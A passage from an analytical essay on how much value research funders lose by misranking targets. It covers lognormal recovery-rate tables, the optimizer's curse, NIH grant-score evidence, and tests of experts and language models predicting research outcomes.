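If σ = 1.5 and a field funds a tenth of its targets, then z = 1.28 and a perfect ranking captures Φ(0.22), or 59%, of the total value. With ρ = 0.5, the field captures Φ(−0.53), or 30%, for a recovery rate of 51%. With ρ = 0.7, the recovery rate is 70%. A random choice captures a tenth of the value, for a recovery rate of 17%.

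The table gives the recovery rate for other cases. Subtracting an entry from 100% gives the misordering cost.

| Share of targets funded | σ | ρ = 0 (random) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 61% | 72% | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| 30% | 1 | 44% | 60% | 72% | 83% | 95% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 36% | 56% | 71% | 84% | 95% |
| 30% | 2 | 32% | 57% | 73% | 87% | 97% |
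| 10% | 0.5 | 46% | 59% | 70% | 81% | 93% |
| 10% | 1 | 26% | 42% | 56% | 72% | 90% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 17% | 35% | 51% | 70% | 90% |
| 10% | 2 | 13% | 32% | 51% | 72% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 29% | 44% | 56% | 71% | 89% |
| 1% | 1 | 11% | 23% | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 5% | 15% | 28% | 49% | 80% |
| 1% | 2 | 3% | 11% | 25% | 48% | 80% |

Once σ reaches 1, the recovery rate depends little on it. For a field that funds a tenth of its targets with ρ = 0.5, doubling σ from 1 to 2 lowers the recovery rate only from 56% to 51%. A larger spread means that missing a top target loses more, but it also makes the top targets so extreme that even a mediocre ranking tends to place them above the funding line. Ranking accuracy matters far more. At σ = 1.5, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 gives the field 37% more benefit from the same budget. Anyone estimating the loss with limited time should therefore spend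 more of it on ρ than on σ, unless the spread might be well below 1.

The recovery rate also depends on the share of targets funded. With σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, it is 71% for a field that funds 30% of its targets and 28% for one that funds 1%. The field that funds 1% has to tell excellent targets from very good ones, and its scores are too noisy for that.

The estimates of σ and ρ must describe the same kind of value, expected or realised. Combining a σ taken from results with a ρ for expected values gives a recovery rate that is correct for neither. Luck that is unrelated to expected value raises σ and lowers ρ in the same proportion, so ρσ and the value the field captures stay the same. The denominator of the recovery rate rises, however, because a perfect ranking of realised values would require foreseeing the luck. Suppose expected values have a σ of 1. If the field ranks them with ρ =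 0.7 and funds a tenth of them, its recovery rate is 72%. If luck raises the realised σ to 1.5, ρ measured against results falls to 0.47 and the recovery rate to 48%, even though the field has made the same decisions and obtained the same benefit.

The formula also assumes that assessors' errors are proportional, so that they are as likely to be wrong by a factor of three about a large target as about a small one. Houchmandzadeh points out that rescaling a trait until its inherited part follows a bell curve also distorts the noise, which can make the equation fail again. Taking logarithms avoids this problem if the errors are proportional. Errors are roughly proportional when an estimate is made by multiplying several uncertain factors, but not when the estimate is always within ten lives of the truth.

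Breeders have used the same method. In *The control of sea lice in Atlantic salmon by selective breeding*, researchers counted lice on 1,405 fish and found that most had few and a small number had many. They assumed that susceptibility to lice was also lognormal and treated its logarithm as the trait under selection.

### Targets missing from the list

Omission lowers the recovery rate even if the assessors rank every listed target perfectly. In the earlier example, σ is 1.5 and the budget covers a tenth of all targets. If 30% of the targets are missing from the list at random, the same budget covers one in seven of the listed targets. The funded targets hold Φ(0.43), or 67%, of the value of the listed targets. The listed targets hold 70% of all the value, so the field captures 47% of the total. With a complete list it would have captured 59%, so the recovery rate is about 80%.

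On average, the field keeps 70% of the value of the true top tenth of targets. It spends the freed money on the next-best targets, which add another 10 percentage points, so the average loss is 20% rather than 30%.

The losses from ranking errors and omissions overlap, so they can't simply be added. With ρ = 0.5 and the same 30% of targets missing at random, the recovery rate is 45%, compared with 51% for a complete list. A field that ranks badly would have passed over many of the missing targets anyway, so finding them all raises its recovery rate by only 6 percentage points, while ranking its incomplete list perfectly would raise it by 35.

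The loss is larger if the missing targets tend to be the valuable ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that a target's unfamiliarity has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of its value, and that the field omits the most unfamiliar 30% of targets. The list is then missing about 65% of the true top tenth and 26% of the rest. Even a perfect ranking of the remaining targets recovers only about 44% of the value, less than the mediocre ranking of a complete list. The replacements cannot make up the loss because many of the next-best targets are missing too.

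This pattern is plausible because people list the problems they already know how to think about, so a target that needs a method from another discipline may not occur to them. Familiar targets have also often had their easiest and most productive work done, which lowers the value of further research on them. However, very large problems are hard to overlook, and someone compiling a list of diseases is unlikely to forget cancer. If the correlation were −0.5, so that the missing targets were mostly minor ones, a perfect ranking would recover about 98%. The same omission rate can therefore cause a field to lose almost none of its potential or more than half of it, so an estimator can't judge the loss well from the number of missing targets alone.

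### Why rank correlation is a poor measure of cost

The formula assumes that assessors are equally accurate throughout the list. Real assessors may be good at spotting hopeless targets and bad at telling good ones from great ones, or the reverse. Ordinary rank correlation does not distinguish these cases, because swapping the 80th and 90th targets lowers it as much as swapping the first and the eleventh.

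Two hypothetical panels show how badly this can mislead. Each ranks a long list with σ = 1.5 for a field that funds a tenth of its targets.

| What the panel can do | Rank correlation with the true order | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the better half from the worse half, and nothing more | 0.75 | 32% |
| Pick out the top tenth, and nothing more | 0.27 | 100% |

The first panel has a much higher correlation but loses two thirds of the achievable value. If its errors had been spread evenly along the list, a rank correlation of 0.75 would have meant a recovery rate of about 76%.

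Measures that give more weight to the top of the list avoid most of this problem. A standard one is *discounted cumulative gain*, developed to judge search engine results. It divides each item's value by a discount that grows with its position, usually log₂(position + 1), and adds up the results. The item in first place counts in full, second place counts 63%, third place 50%, and fifth place 39%. Dividing the total by the total for the ideal order gives a score of up to 100%.

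In the five-target example, the order A, E, D, C, B recovers far more value than B, C, A, D, E but has a lower rank correlation. Discounted cumulative gain ranks the two orders correctly, at 94% and 70%, but neither figure is a recovery rate. The logarithmic discount is a convention about how far down a page of search results people look, and a funder has no reason to adopt it. The second order scores 70% mainly because A still earns half credit in third place, but a field with money for two targets would not fund A at all.

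An estimator who knows the budget can replace the conventional discount with one that counts funded positions in full and the rest as zero. The measure then equals the recovery rate. If the budget is uncertain, the discount at each position can be the chance that the position will be funded.

### Why the top targets disappoint

Funders also use scores to predict what their money will achieve, but the highest scores usually overestimate it. Even if assessors are as likely to underestimate a target as to overestimate it, the overestimated targets are more likely to reach the top of the list. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

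In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate of their value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2.

The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than "The Optimizer's Curse" first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces figures that a simulation error had made too low. It raises the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for options two standard deviations apart. The original chances of choosing the best option, 73% and 92% respectively,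 were correct.

A large disappointment does not imply a large misordering cost. Disappointment is greatest when all three options are worth zero, yet the choice then loses nothing because no other choice would have done better. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, similarly argues that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of the total, not bad decisions.

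That is true when all the estimates are equally noisy. When some are noisier than others, the curse also leads to bad decisions, because the noisiest estimates are the most likely to be far too high. Speculative targets then crowd out well-understood ones only because assessors know less about them.

The repair is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull harder on the noisier ones. Smith and Winkler derive it from Bayesian statistics, which combines new evidence with what one believed beforehand. For values and errors that follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

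adjusted estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

where k = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance). If the errors are as widely spread as the true values, k is 0.5 and the adjustment halves the distance from the average.

For lognormal values, the same adjustment applies to the logarithms. Converting the result back into an expected value gives

expected value = m × (estimate ÷ m)^k × exp((1 − k)σ²/2)

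where m is the median value. The last factor allows for the chance that an uncertain target is enormously valuable, which raises its mean above its median.

In an invented example, targets have a median value of 10 and σ = 1.5. Assessors estimate a familiar target at 100, with k = 0.81, and a speculative one at 200, with k = 0.25. These values of k correspond to ranking accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, since k equals ρ² when errors are unrelated to true values. After adjustment, the familiar target is worth about 80 and the speculative one about 49, so their order reverses. The speculative target would have needed an estimate of about 1,400 to match the familiar one.

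The adjustment also raises low estimates for speculative targets. If assessors had put both targets at 5, the familiar one would be worth about 7 and the speculative one about 20, because a low estimate based on thin evidence is only weak evidence that the target has low value. A funder who discounts every speculative target in the same way will undervalue those with low estimates.

If every estimate has the same k, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking, so it corrects the promised benefits but leaves the recovery rate the same. In either case, k and the average are difficult to choose. According to the blog post, Smith and Winkler's paper and a 2007 paper the blogger wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu both use hierarchical models, which estimate such quantities partly from the whole set of estimates. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues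 (2026) report that their refinement reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. No such method can remove an error that all the estimates share, such as a mistaken belief that a whole class of targets is promising.

### Gains that are not there

The same bias affects claims about how much a better allocation would achieve. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested how large the false gains can be. (The winner's curse is the older name for a related effect in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.)

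Bastani and colleagues used the placement of refugees in US cities as their case. Earlier researchers had trained statistical models on past placements, used them to assign refugees to the cities where they seemed most likely to find work, and predicted employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated placements in which no gain was possible. A refugee's chance of a job depended on the person and on the city, but not on how well the two matched. With every city full, moving people around could change who found work but not how many.

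The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more in 43 cities, repeating the exercise 250 times. When they used the same model to choose the placements and to evaluate them, boosted decision trees, the type of model used in one of the original studies, produced false gains of around 60%. Two other types produced moderate false gains, though the researchers warn that those types did worse in other versions of the simulation.

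The usual safeguards did not solve the problem. The models predicted employment accurately on average, but the optimisation favoured cases where they overestimated it. Retraining the models on resampled data reduced the false gains for some types but not others. A method that relied only on actual outcomes was unbiased, but too noisy with 43 cities to show whether a policy worked. Bastani and colleagues do not claim that the original placement policies were ineffective. One of the original teams has since begun evaluating its policy from actual outcomes, with preliminary results that they describe as promising.

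They also searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement. Of the 55 they found, 53 evaluated the improvement with a model, and 35 of those reused the model that had produced the decision. Only nine of the 53 gave a confidence interval for the improvement.

Anyone who proposes a new priority list and calculates its benefits from the scores that produced it makes the same mistake. If σ = 1.5, ρ = 0.5, the funded share is again a tenth, and the errors are unrelated to the true values, the estimates have a spread of 3, twice the true spread. Taken at face value, they imply that the chosen targets hold 96% of the total value, which would make the list 9.6 times as good as a random choice. It is actually about 3 times as good, and even a perfect ranking would be 5.9 times as good.

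A second team could make new estimates of the value of the chosen targets and, for comparison, of a random sample of the others. If its errors were independent of the first team's, its estimates would on average give the true factor of 3. In practice the two teams will share some errors, which can preserve the false gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for statistical models, choosing a policy with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other does not remove the false gain if the models trained on the two halves are biased in the same direction.

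## Estimating how accurately targets can be ranked

Ranking accuracy (ρ) affects the recovery rate more than any other input, but it can't be estimated from a priority list alone. Estimating it requires comparing assessors' judgements with later results. In many of the available tests, an assessor picks the better of two proposals, and researchers count how often the choice was right.

### From pairs to a correlation

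Let P be the share of pairs that the assessor ranks correctly. If the pairs are random, and both the scores and the logarithms of the true values follow bell curves, then

ρ = sin(π(P − 0.5))

with the angle in radians. The formula comes from a geometric argument:

1. For each pair, take the difference between the two scores and the difference between the two log values. Across many pairs, these differences also follow bell curves, and their correlation is again ρ.
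2. The assessor is right when both differences have the same sign.
3. Rescale the differences to a standard deviation of 1. The value difference can then be written as X and the score difference as ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Y, where X and Y are independent. Plotted on a graph, the points (X, Y) scatter equally in every direction from the origin.
4. One line through the origin separates positive from negative value differences, and another does the same for score differences. They cross at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The signs disagree in the two wedges between the lines, which hold a share arccos(ρ)/π of the points.

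So P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which rearranges into the formula. Taking logarithms never changes which of two targets is worth more, so using the estimator requires knowing only which one turned out better, not by how much.

The table converts P into ρ, and then into results for a field with σ = 1.5 that funds a tenth of its targets.

| Pairs ranked correctly (P) | ρ | Recovery rate | Benefit compared with random choice |
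|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 17% | 1.0 times |
| 55% | 0.16 | 25% | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 0.31 | 35% | 2.1 times |
| 65% | 0.45 | 47% | 2.7 times |
| 70% | 0.59 | 59% | 3.4 times |
| 77% | 0.75 | 75% | 4.4 times |
| 90% | 0.95 | 95% | 5.6 times |

An assessor who gets 60% of pairs right doubles the benefit of choosing by coin toss, but small tests can't reliably measure an edge of that size. If an assessor gets 70 of 100 independent pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for P runs from about 61% to 79%, so ρ could be between 0.34 and 0.79.

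The formula also gives the wrong answer when the pairs are not random. People who build tests often leave out close calls, which makes the test easier. For two targets whose log values are d standard deviations apart, the chance of a correct ranking is

Φ(ρd ÷ √(2(1 − ρ²)))

With ρ = 0.5, an assessor ranks 67% of random pairs correctly, but 79% of pairs two standard deviations apart and 89% of pairs three apart. Putting that 89% into the sine formula would give an estimate of 0.94 for ρ instead of 0.5.

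### Grant scores and later results

The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score grant applications. Each application gets a percentile, where 0 is the best, and the NIH mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed about 137,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the publications that acknowledged each grant, the citations to those publications, and related patents.

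A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 19% fewer citations. The difference was still 15% after the economists adjusted for the field, the year and the applicant's record and institution, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. The difference was larger, at 22%, for the number of papers among the most cited 0.1%. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* quotes the economist Lars Lefgren, who called this good news because it suggests that reviewers on average "have a clue".

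Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Even among grants with the best possible percentile (0), 17% produced no citations.

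The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues report an r² of 0.0078, which is a correlation of about 0.09. They also report an "area under the curve" of 0.54, which is the chance that a grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half. The sine formula would give a ρ of 0.13, but pairs from opposite halves are further apart in citations than random pairs, and correcting for that gives 0.09 again. Li and Agha's grants had a median of 116 citations and a mean of 291, which implies a σ of about 1.4 for log citations. Dividing 0.21, the effect of one standard deviation of score on log citations, by this σ gives a ρ of about 0.15.

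Both figures are too low for judging the whole review process, because they describe only grants that had already passed it. Reviewers may be good at rejecting poor applications, but the data contain almost none of these. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range, and the usual correction is

ρ = ru ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the funded grants and u is the spread of scores among all applications divided by the spread among the funded ones. For the top fifth of a bell curve, u is about 2.1. A correlation of 0.09 then becomes 0.19, and 0.15 becomes about 0.3. With σ = 1.5 and a tenth of applications funded, a ρ of 0.19 yields 1.6 times as much as random choice.

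The correction assumes that the straight-line relationship between scores and results continues among rejected applications, which nobody can check directly. Many rejected projects never happen, and those that do have less money, so a poor result may reflect the lack of a grant. Li and Agha left out rejected applications for that reason. About 1% of the funded grants had percentiles worse than 50, and these did better than their scores predicted. But officials had picked them as exceptions, so we can infer little from them about other applications with similar scores.

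Reviewers also seem more accurate at the very top than just below it. Fang and colleagues found that grants with percentiles of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but found no such advantage from 3 to 20. Li and Agha likewise found the steepest relationship among the best scores, where moving from the 10th percentile to near 0 roughly doubled the number of papers in the most cited 0.1%. A single correlation does not show this pattern. For most applications near the funding line, the score is of very little use in deciding which should get the money.

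Citations measure value imperfectly and can make reviewers look better or worse than they are. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tighter budgets meant that later grants needed better scores. Those two trends would produce some correlation between scores and citations even if reviewers had no insight. A reviewer may also correctly foresee that a grant will save lives, yet seem mistaken because it earns few citations.

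Accuracy can also differ between types of proposal. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that agencies typically rank proposals by average score. Novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer, so they are less likely to win funding. If a few enthusiasts are sometimes right about such ideas, averaging the scores loses useful information.

### Predicting which idea will work

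Grant studies measure outcomes years after funding, and only for funded proposals, so they miss much of the range of proposals. Machine learning allows a cleaner test because researchers often evaluate two methods on the same benchmark (a standard set of problems with a numerical score). Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and asked people and language models which idea had worked better.

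Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs from natural language processing, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact raised accuracy only to 60%. A version of the language model GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for searching earlier papers, was right on 64.4%. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, it was right on 77%, while leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

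The experts may be better at ranking targets than their result suggests. With 45 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 64%, so their ρ could be as high as 0.4. They also spent an average of only nine minutes on each judgement. But if they had some skill, combining five votes should have made them more accurate. Wen and colleagues report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time. This is little evidence of a shared professional view, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

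The trained model's 77% accuracy also can't simply be put into the formula to give a ρ of 0.75, because both ideas in each pair came from the same paper, and authors tend to publish comparisons that their own method wins. The team checked whether the model was just favouring newer or longer descriptions and found little sign of it. In a more demanding test on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had since carried out, accuracy fell to 63.6%, which gives a ρ of about 0.41. That figure is rough because the test used so few ideas.

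*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) introduces a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas, built from public leaderboards. A small model trained on most of these pairs got 77.1% of the test pairs right, against 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5, which had no such training. The team had dropped pairs that were close in performance, which made the test easier than ranking random pairs. Here the remaining gaps are known, so the scores can be corrected for this. Of the 869 test pairs, 494 were about one standard deviation apart in performance, 284 about two and 91 about three. If performance follows a bell curve, the correction lowers the small model's ρ from 0.75 to about 0.59, which means it would get about 70% of random pairs right. GPT-5's ρ falls from 0.34 to 0.25.

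Even 0.59 may be too high. Mule and colleagues used training and test ideas with similar publication dates, so the model learned from work done at the same time as the work it was judging, whereas a funder can learn only from past work. Benchmark performance is also only one part of a target's value, and probably among the easiest to predict. An assessor who always knew which of two methods would score higher might still not know whether either addressed a problem worth solving.

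Comparing pairs of similar ideas cannot reveal errors that affect a whole class of proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) had researchers carry out ideas written by experts or by a language model. Reviewers rated the model's ideas higher before the work, but afterwards the scores of those ideas fell more than those of the experts' ideas, and their lead disappeared. Reviewers who ranked all the ideas together beforehand would therefore have put too many of the model's ideas at the top, however well they ranked ideas from the same source.

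### When agreement stands in for results

Many fields have no benchmark to settle which of two ideas was better. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is one of them, because much of its work concerns systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tests language models against the judgements of experienced safety researchers, using 92 pairs drawn from 50 research proposals. The team estimates that researchers get 77% of the pairs right, while the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 60%.

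To build the test, the team used a language model to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers took part, with four assigned to each question. They scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The team then kept pairs that met three conditions:

- One researcher, whose preference became the "correct" answer, reported strong confidence about both proposals after the discussion.
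- That researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points.
- Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs. Without this limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166.

To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement depended heavily on which judgements they kept:

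| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |
| Final set of pairs | 77% |

The first five rows cover proposals written for the same question, and the 83% is based on only 18 comparisons. Most pairs in the final set come from different questions. Without the filters, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance.

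The 77% is uncertain. The team could measure agreement on 85 of the 92 pairs. Other ways of choosing which pairs to drop give 70% to 82%, and removing the four most common proposals lowers it to about 70%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers. The team also tested its confidence and score-gap filters on the same data it used to measure agreement, so some of the improvement may be luck. On the other hand, for most pairs the team had to compare scores from two different people, who may use the scale differently, and this could lower agreement. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

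The main problem is that nobody has carried out the 50 proposals and measured what they achieved, so we can't tell whether the rankings the researchers agreed on are accurate. All ten researchers came from two organisations and worked to the same written criteria, so they could agree and all be wrong. The discussions also showed that about a fifth of disagreements arose because people gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Those disagreements may reflect different measures of benefit rather than errors.

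Agreement can still set a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose two assessors are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The correlation between their scores is then ρ², because each score matches the other only through the true value. Any shared errors would raise the correlation without making either assessor more accurate, so

ρ ≤ √(correlation between assessors)

The 53% agreement before discussion gives a correlation of about 0.09, so a single researcher's ρ is at most about 0.31. Allowing for sampling error, this ceiling could be as high as 0.5. For confident judgements after discussion, 68% agreement gives a ceiling of 0.73, but these were less than a fifth of the total. The proposals had survived several rounds of selection before the researchers saw them, and researchers would probably agree more about a list that still included the bad ones.

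Averaging several researchers' scores may be an easy way to rank targets more accurately. If one researcher's scores have a ρ of 0.31 and errors are independent, the average of five researchers' scores has a ρ of 0.58. Averaging does not remove shared errors, however, and the five-person votes in Wen and colleagues' test show that a panel can still do no better than chance.

The models' scores show little sign of good judgement so far. If a model guessed on all 92 pairs, its score would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to score about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more computation, which suggests some real ability, but other models did not improve similarly. The comparison with human researchers also favours the humans, because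 they discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models did not.

TastyBench, an earlier test by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors (2025), uses later citations instead of opinion as its standard. The team selected 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which they gained citations in their first 15 months. They gave models a short description of each paper's core idea, asked which of two ideas was better, and turned the answers into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 all did poorly. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it could read the full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results.

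Citation velocity avoids the circularity of testing judgement against judgement, but it favours fashionable topics and well-known authors. The test also left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, so its range is restricted in the same way as in the grant studies. With 38 papers, a measured correlation can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction, which is as large as the effect an estimator would be looking for. No humans took the test, so it cannot show whether experts would have done better.

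### How far researchers differ

Another approach is to estimate how much more the best researchers achieve by choosing better experiments, a skill people in AI call *research taste*. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, puts the gap in taste between an AI company's median and best researchers at a factor of about 3. The AI Futures Model, a later forecasting model, uses a factor of 3.7 between the median researcher and one at the 99.9th percentile. It assumes that taste is lognormally distributed, so each additional standard deviation of taste multiplies progress per experiment by about 1.5.

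These factors are guesses. Part of the support for the scale is a survey of 12 people, whose answers suggested that each standard deviation of skill brings roughly the same proportional gain near the top as lower down. The forecasters warned against relying heavily on those answers. Nobody observed researchers choosing experiments and then measured the results.

Pay may be a poor guide to how much researchers differ in skill. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and over $30 million for the most sought-after people at leading companies. It argues that the gap in skill could be much smaller, because a slight improvement to a product with almost a billion users is worth a great deal. In its example, a company can run only ten large experiments at a time, and a star gets useful insights from three of them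 while a very good researcher gets them from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not close that gap, so the company pays heavily for the star. Epoch AI knows of no good measure of researcher quality that would show how large the gap in skill is.

Even if the factor were reliable, ρ could not be calculated from it alone. Suppose a researcher can run a tenth of the experiments under consideration and σ is 1.5. Choosing by a perfect ranking would then achieve 5.9 times as much as choosing at random. If the best researcher ranked perfectly and achieved 3.7 times as much as the median researcher, the median researcher's ρ would be about 0.19. If they could each run only one experiment in a hundred, the same 3.7-fold difference would imply that the median researcher's ρ was about 0.49. Taste also includes thinking of experiments that nobody else would have listed, so part of the gap between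 the best and median researchers may have nothing to do with ranking.

### Can anyone foresee the value of research?

Some people would reject any attempt to rank targets because they think nobody can recognise the most valuable research in advance. Polanyi argues in "The Republic of Science" that science advances by unpredictable steps and that its practical benefits are "doubly unpredictable". He recalls that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme for a technical use of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. A panel has little chance of foreseeing the uses of a theory that does not exist yet if Polanyi and Russell could not see a use for one that was forty years old.

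The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the steps leading to a great discovery rarely resemble the discovery itself. In their experiments, simulated robots rewarded for getting closer to the end of a maze got stuck in dead ends, while robots rewarded only for doing something new reached the end more often. If research is like the maze, ranking targets by how directly they seem to lead to a goal could do worse than chance.

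The value of research can be hard to predict. In *A Defense of Weird Research*, Mousa and Gilbert trace oral rehydration therapy, which has saved more than 70 million lives, to work on frog skin. Gila monster venom led to drugs such as Ozempic, and bacteria from geysers led to PCR, the standard method for detecting DNA in small samples. In 1987, Japanese scientists noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. It took 18 years for others to recognise them as part of an immune system and another seven to turn them into the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and no assessor in 1987 could have foreseen how valuable the work would be.

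These examples show that assessors miss some enormous successes, but they do not show that ρ is zero. Estimating ρ also requires knowing how many equally odd projects led nowhere and how many major discoveries came from work that had looked promising, and stories of accidental discovery leave out both. Mousa and Gilbert themselves defend peer review as an imperfect but competitive way to find the strongest proposals. They note that the NIH and the US National Science Foundation typically fund fewer than 30% of applicants, so a strange-sounding project with a federal grant has already beaten many others.

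Even a very inaccurate ranking can be worthwhile. With σ = 1.5 and a tenth of targets funded, a ranking with ρ = 0.3 gets about 40% of pairs wrong but captures 20% of the total value, twice as much as random choice. Ranking has no advantage over random choice if ρ is zero, and does worse if ρ is negative. For example, if assessors preferred the obvious route and it was usually a dead end, ρ might be −0.1, and the field would capture 8% of the value instead of the 10% it would get by choosing at random.

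Polanyi's argument is strongest where the benefits are remote. Suppose reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2 with the scientific importance of the results, and scientific importance correlates at 0.3 with eventual practical benefit (the second figure is invented). If scores predict practical benefit only through scientific importance, the two correlations multiply, giving a ρ of 0.06. Ranking would then beat random choice by only 17%, and the cost of running the review might cancel the gain. The grant studies cannot rule this out for basic research, because they measured papers, citations and patents rather than practical benefits such as lives saved.

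For a field with no data of its own, a ρ of 0.1 to 0.5 against realised values seems defensible, with a central range of 0.2 to 0.3, where the corrected grant figures fall. The specially trained models did better, but on a narrower task with quick results. Values near 0.1 suit basic research with distant benefits, and values near 0.5 suit targets whose results arrive soon and are easy to measure. Multiplying these figures by the ratio of the realised σ to the expected σ converts them to correlations with expected values.

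## Adjusting for diminishing returns and links between targets

The recovery rates so far assume that a field either funds a target or doesn't, and that every funded target gets the same amount. Real funders also decide how much each target gets, and the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the tenth. Targets also affect one another. The answer to one question may be worthless without the answer to another, or may make the other unnecessary.

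### Equal marginal value

When returns diminish, a field should divide its effort among more than one target. Each unit of effort spent on the best target lowers the value of the next unit there, until a second target offers more, and later a third. If the field always puts its next unit where it adds the most, every funded target ends up with the same *marginal value*, the benefit from one more unit of effort. The first unit spent on any unfunded target would add no more than that. If marginal values differ, moving a unit from a target where it adds less to one where it adds more raises the total.

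Comparing targets by their average benefit per unit of effort can favor the wrong one. Suppose target A has absorbed ten units of effort and produced a benefit of 100, while target B has absorbed two units and produced 8. A's average is 10 per unit and B's is 4. If one more unit would add about 2 to A and about 3 to B, the field gains by moving effort from A to B, even though A has the higher average. Track records consist mostly of averages, so past success alone is a weak reason to give a target more effort.

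A target's value, as defined earlier, is its marginal value, so every funded target in a perfectly funded field has the same value. Values in such a field can have a heavy-tailed spread only if the estimator compares targets at equal levels of funding. A large spread at *current* levels of funding is evidence of misallocation.

### Logarithmic returns

The loss has a simple formula when benefits grow with the logarithm of effort. Let xᵢ be the effort on target i, and let total benefit be Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to one. The next unit of effort on target i is worth wᵢ/xᵢ, so doubling the effort on a target halves the value of its next unit.

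1. At the best allocation, wᵢ/xᵢ is the same for every target, so effort is proportional to weight. Since the weights add up to one, the ideal shares of the budget equal the weights.
2. With a budget B, the ideal allocation yields Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢB), and actual shares sᵢ yield Σ wᵢ ln(sᵢB). When one is subtracted from the other, B cancels, leaving a loss of D = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/sᵢ).
3. A smaller budget fB, allocated perfectly, yields ln f more than the ideal, which is a negative amount because f is below one. It matches the actual result when f = e^(−D).

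Information theorists call D the *relative entropy* of the actual shares from the ideal ones. It is zero only when the shares are identical. The fraction e^(−D) is the *budget equivalent*, the share of the present budget that would achieve the present result if the field allocated it perfectly. The recovery rate doesn't work here because a logarithmic benefit has no natural zero. Counting effort in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes the ratio between two benefits but not the budget equivalent.

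For example, suppose three targets have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a field gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 of its budget. Then

D = 0.6 ln 6 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.1 ln(1/6) = 1.075 + 0 − 0.179 ≈ 0.90

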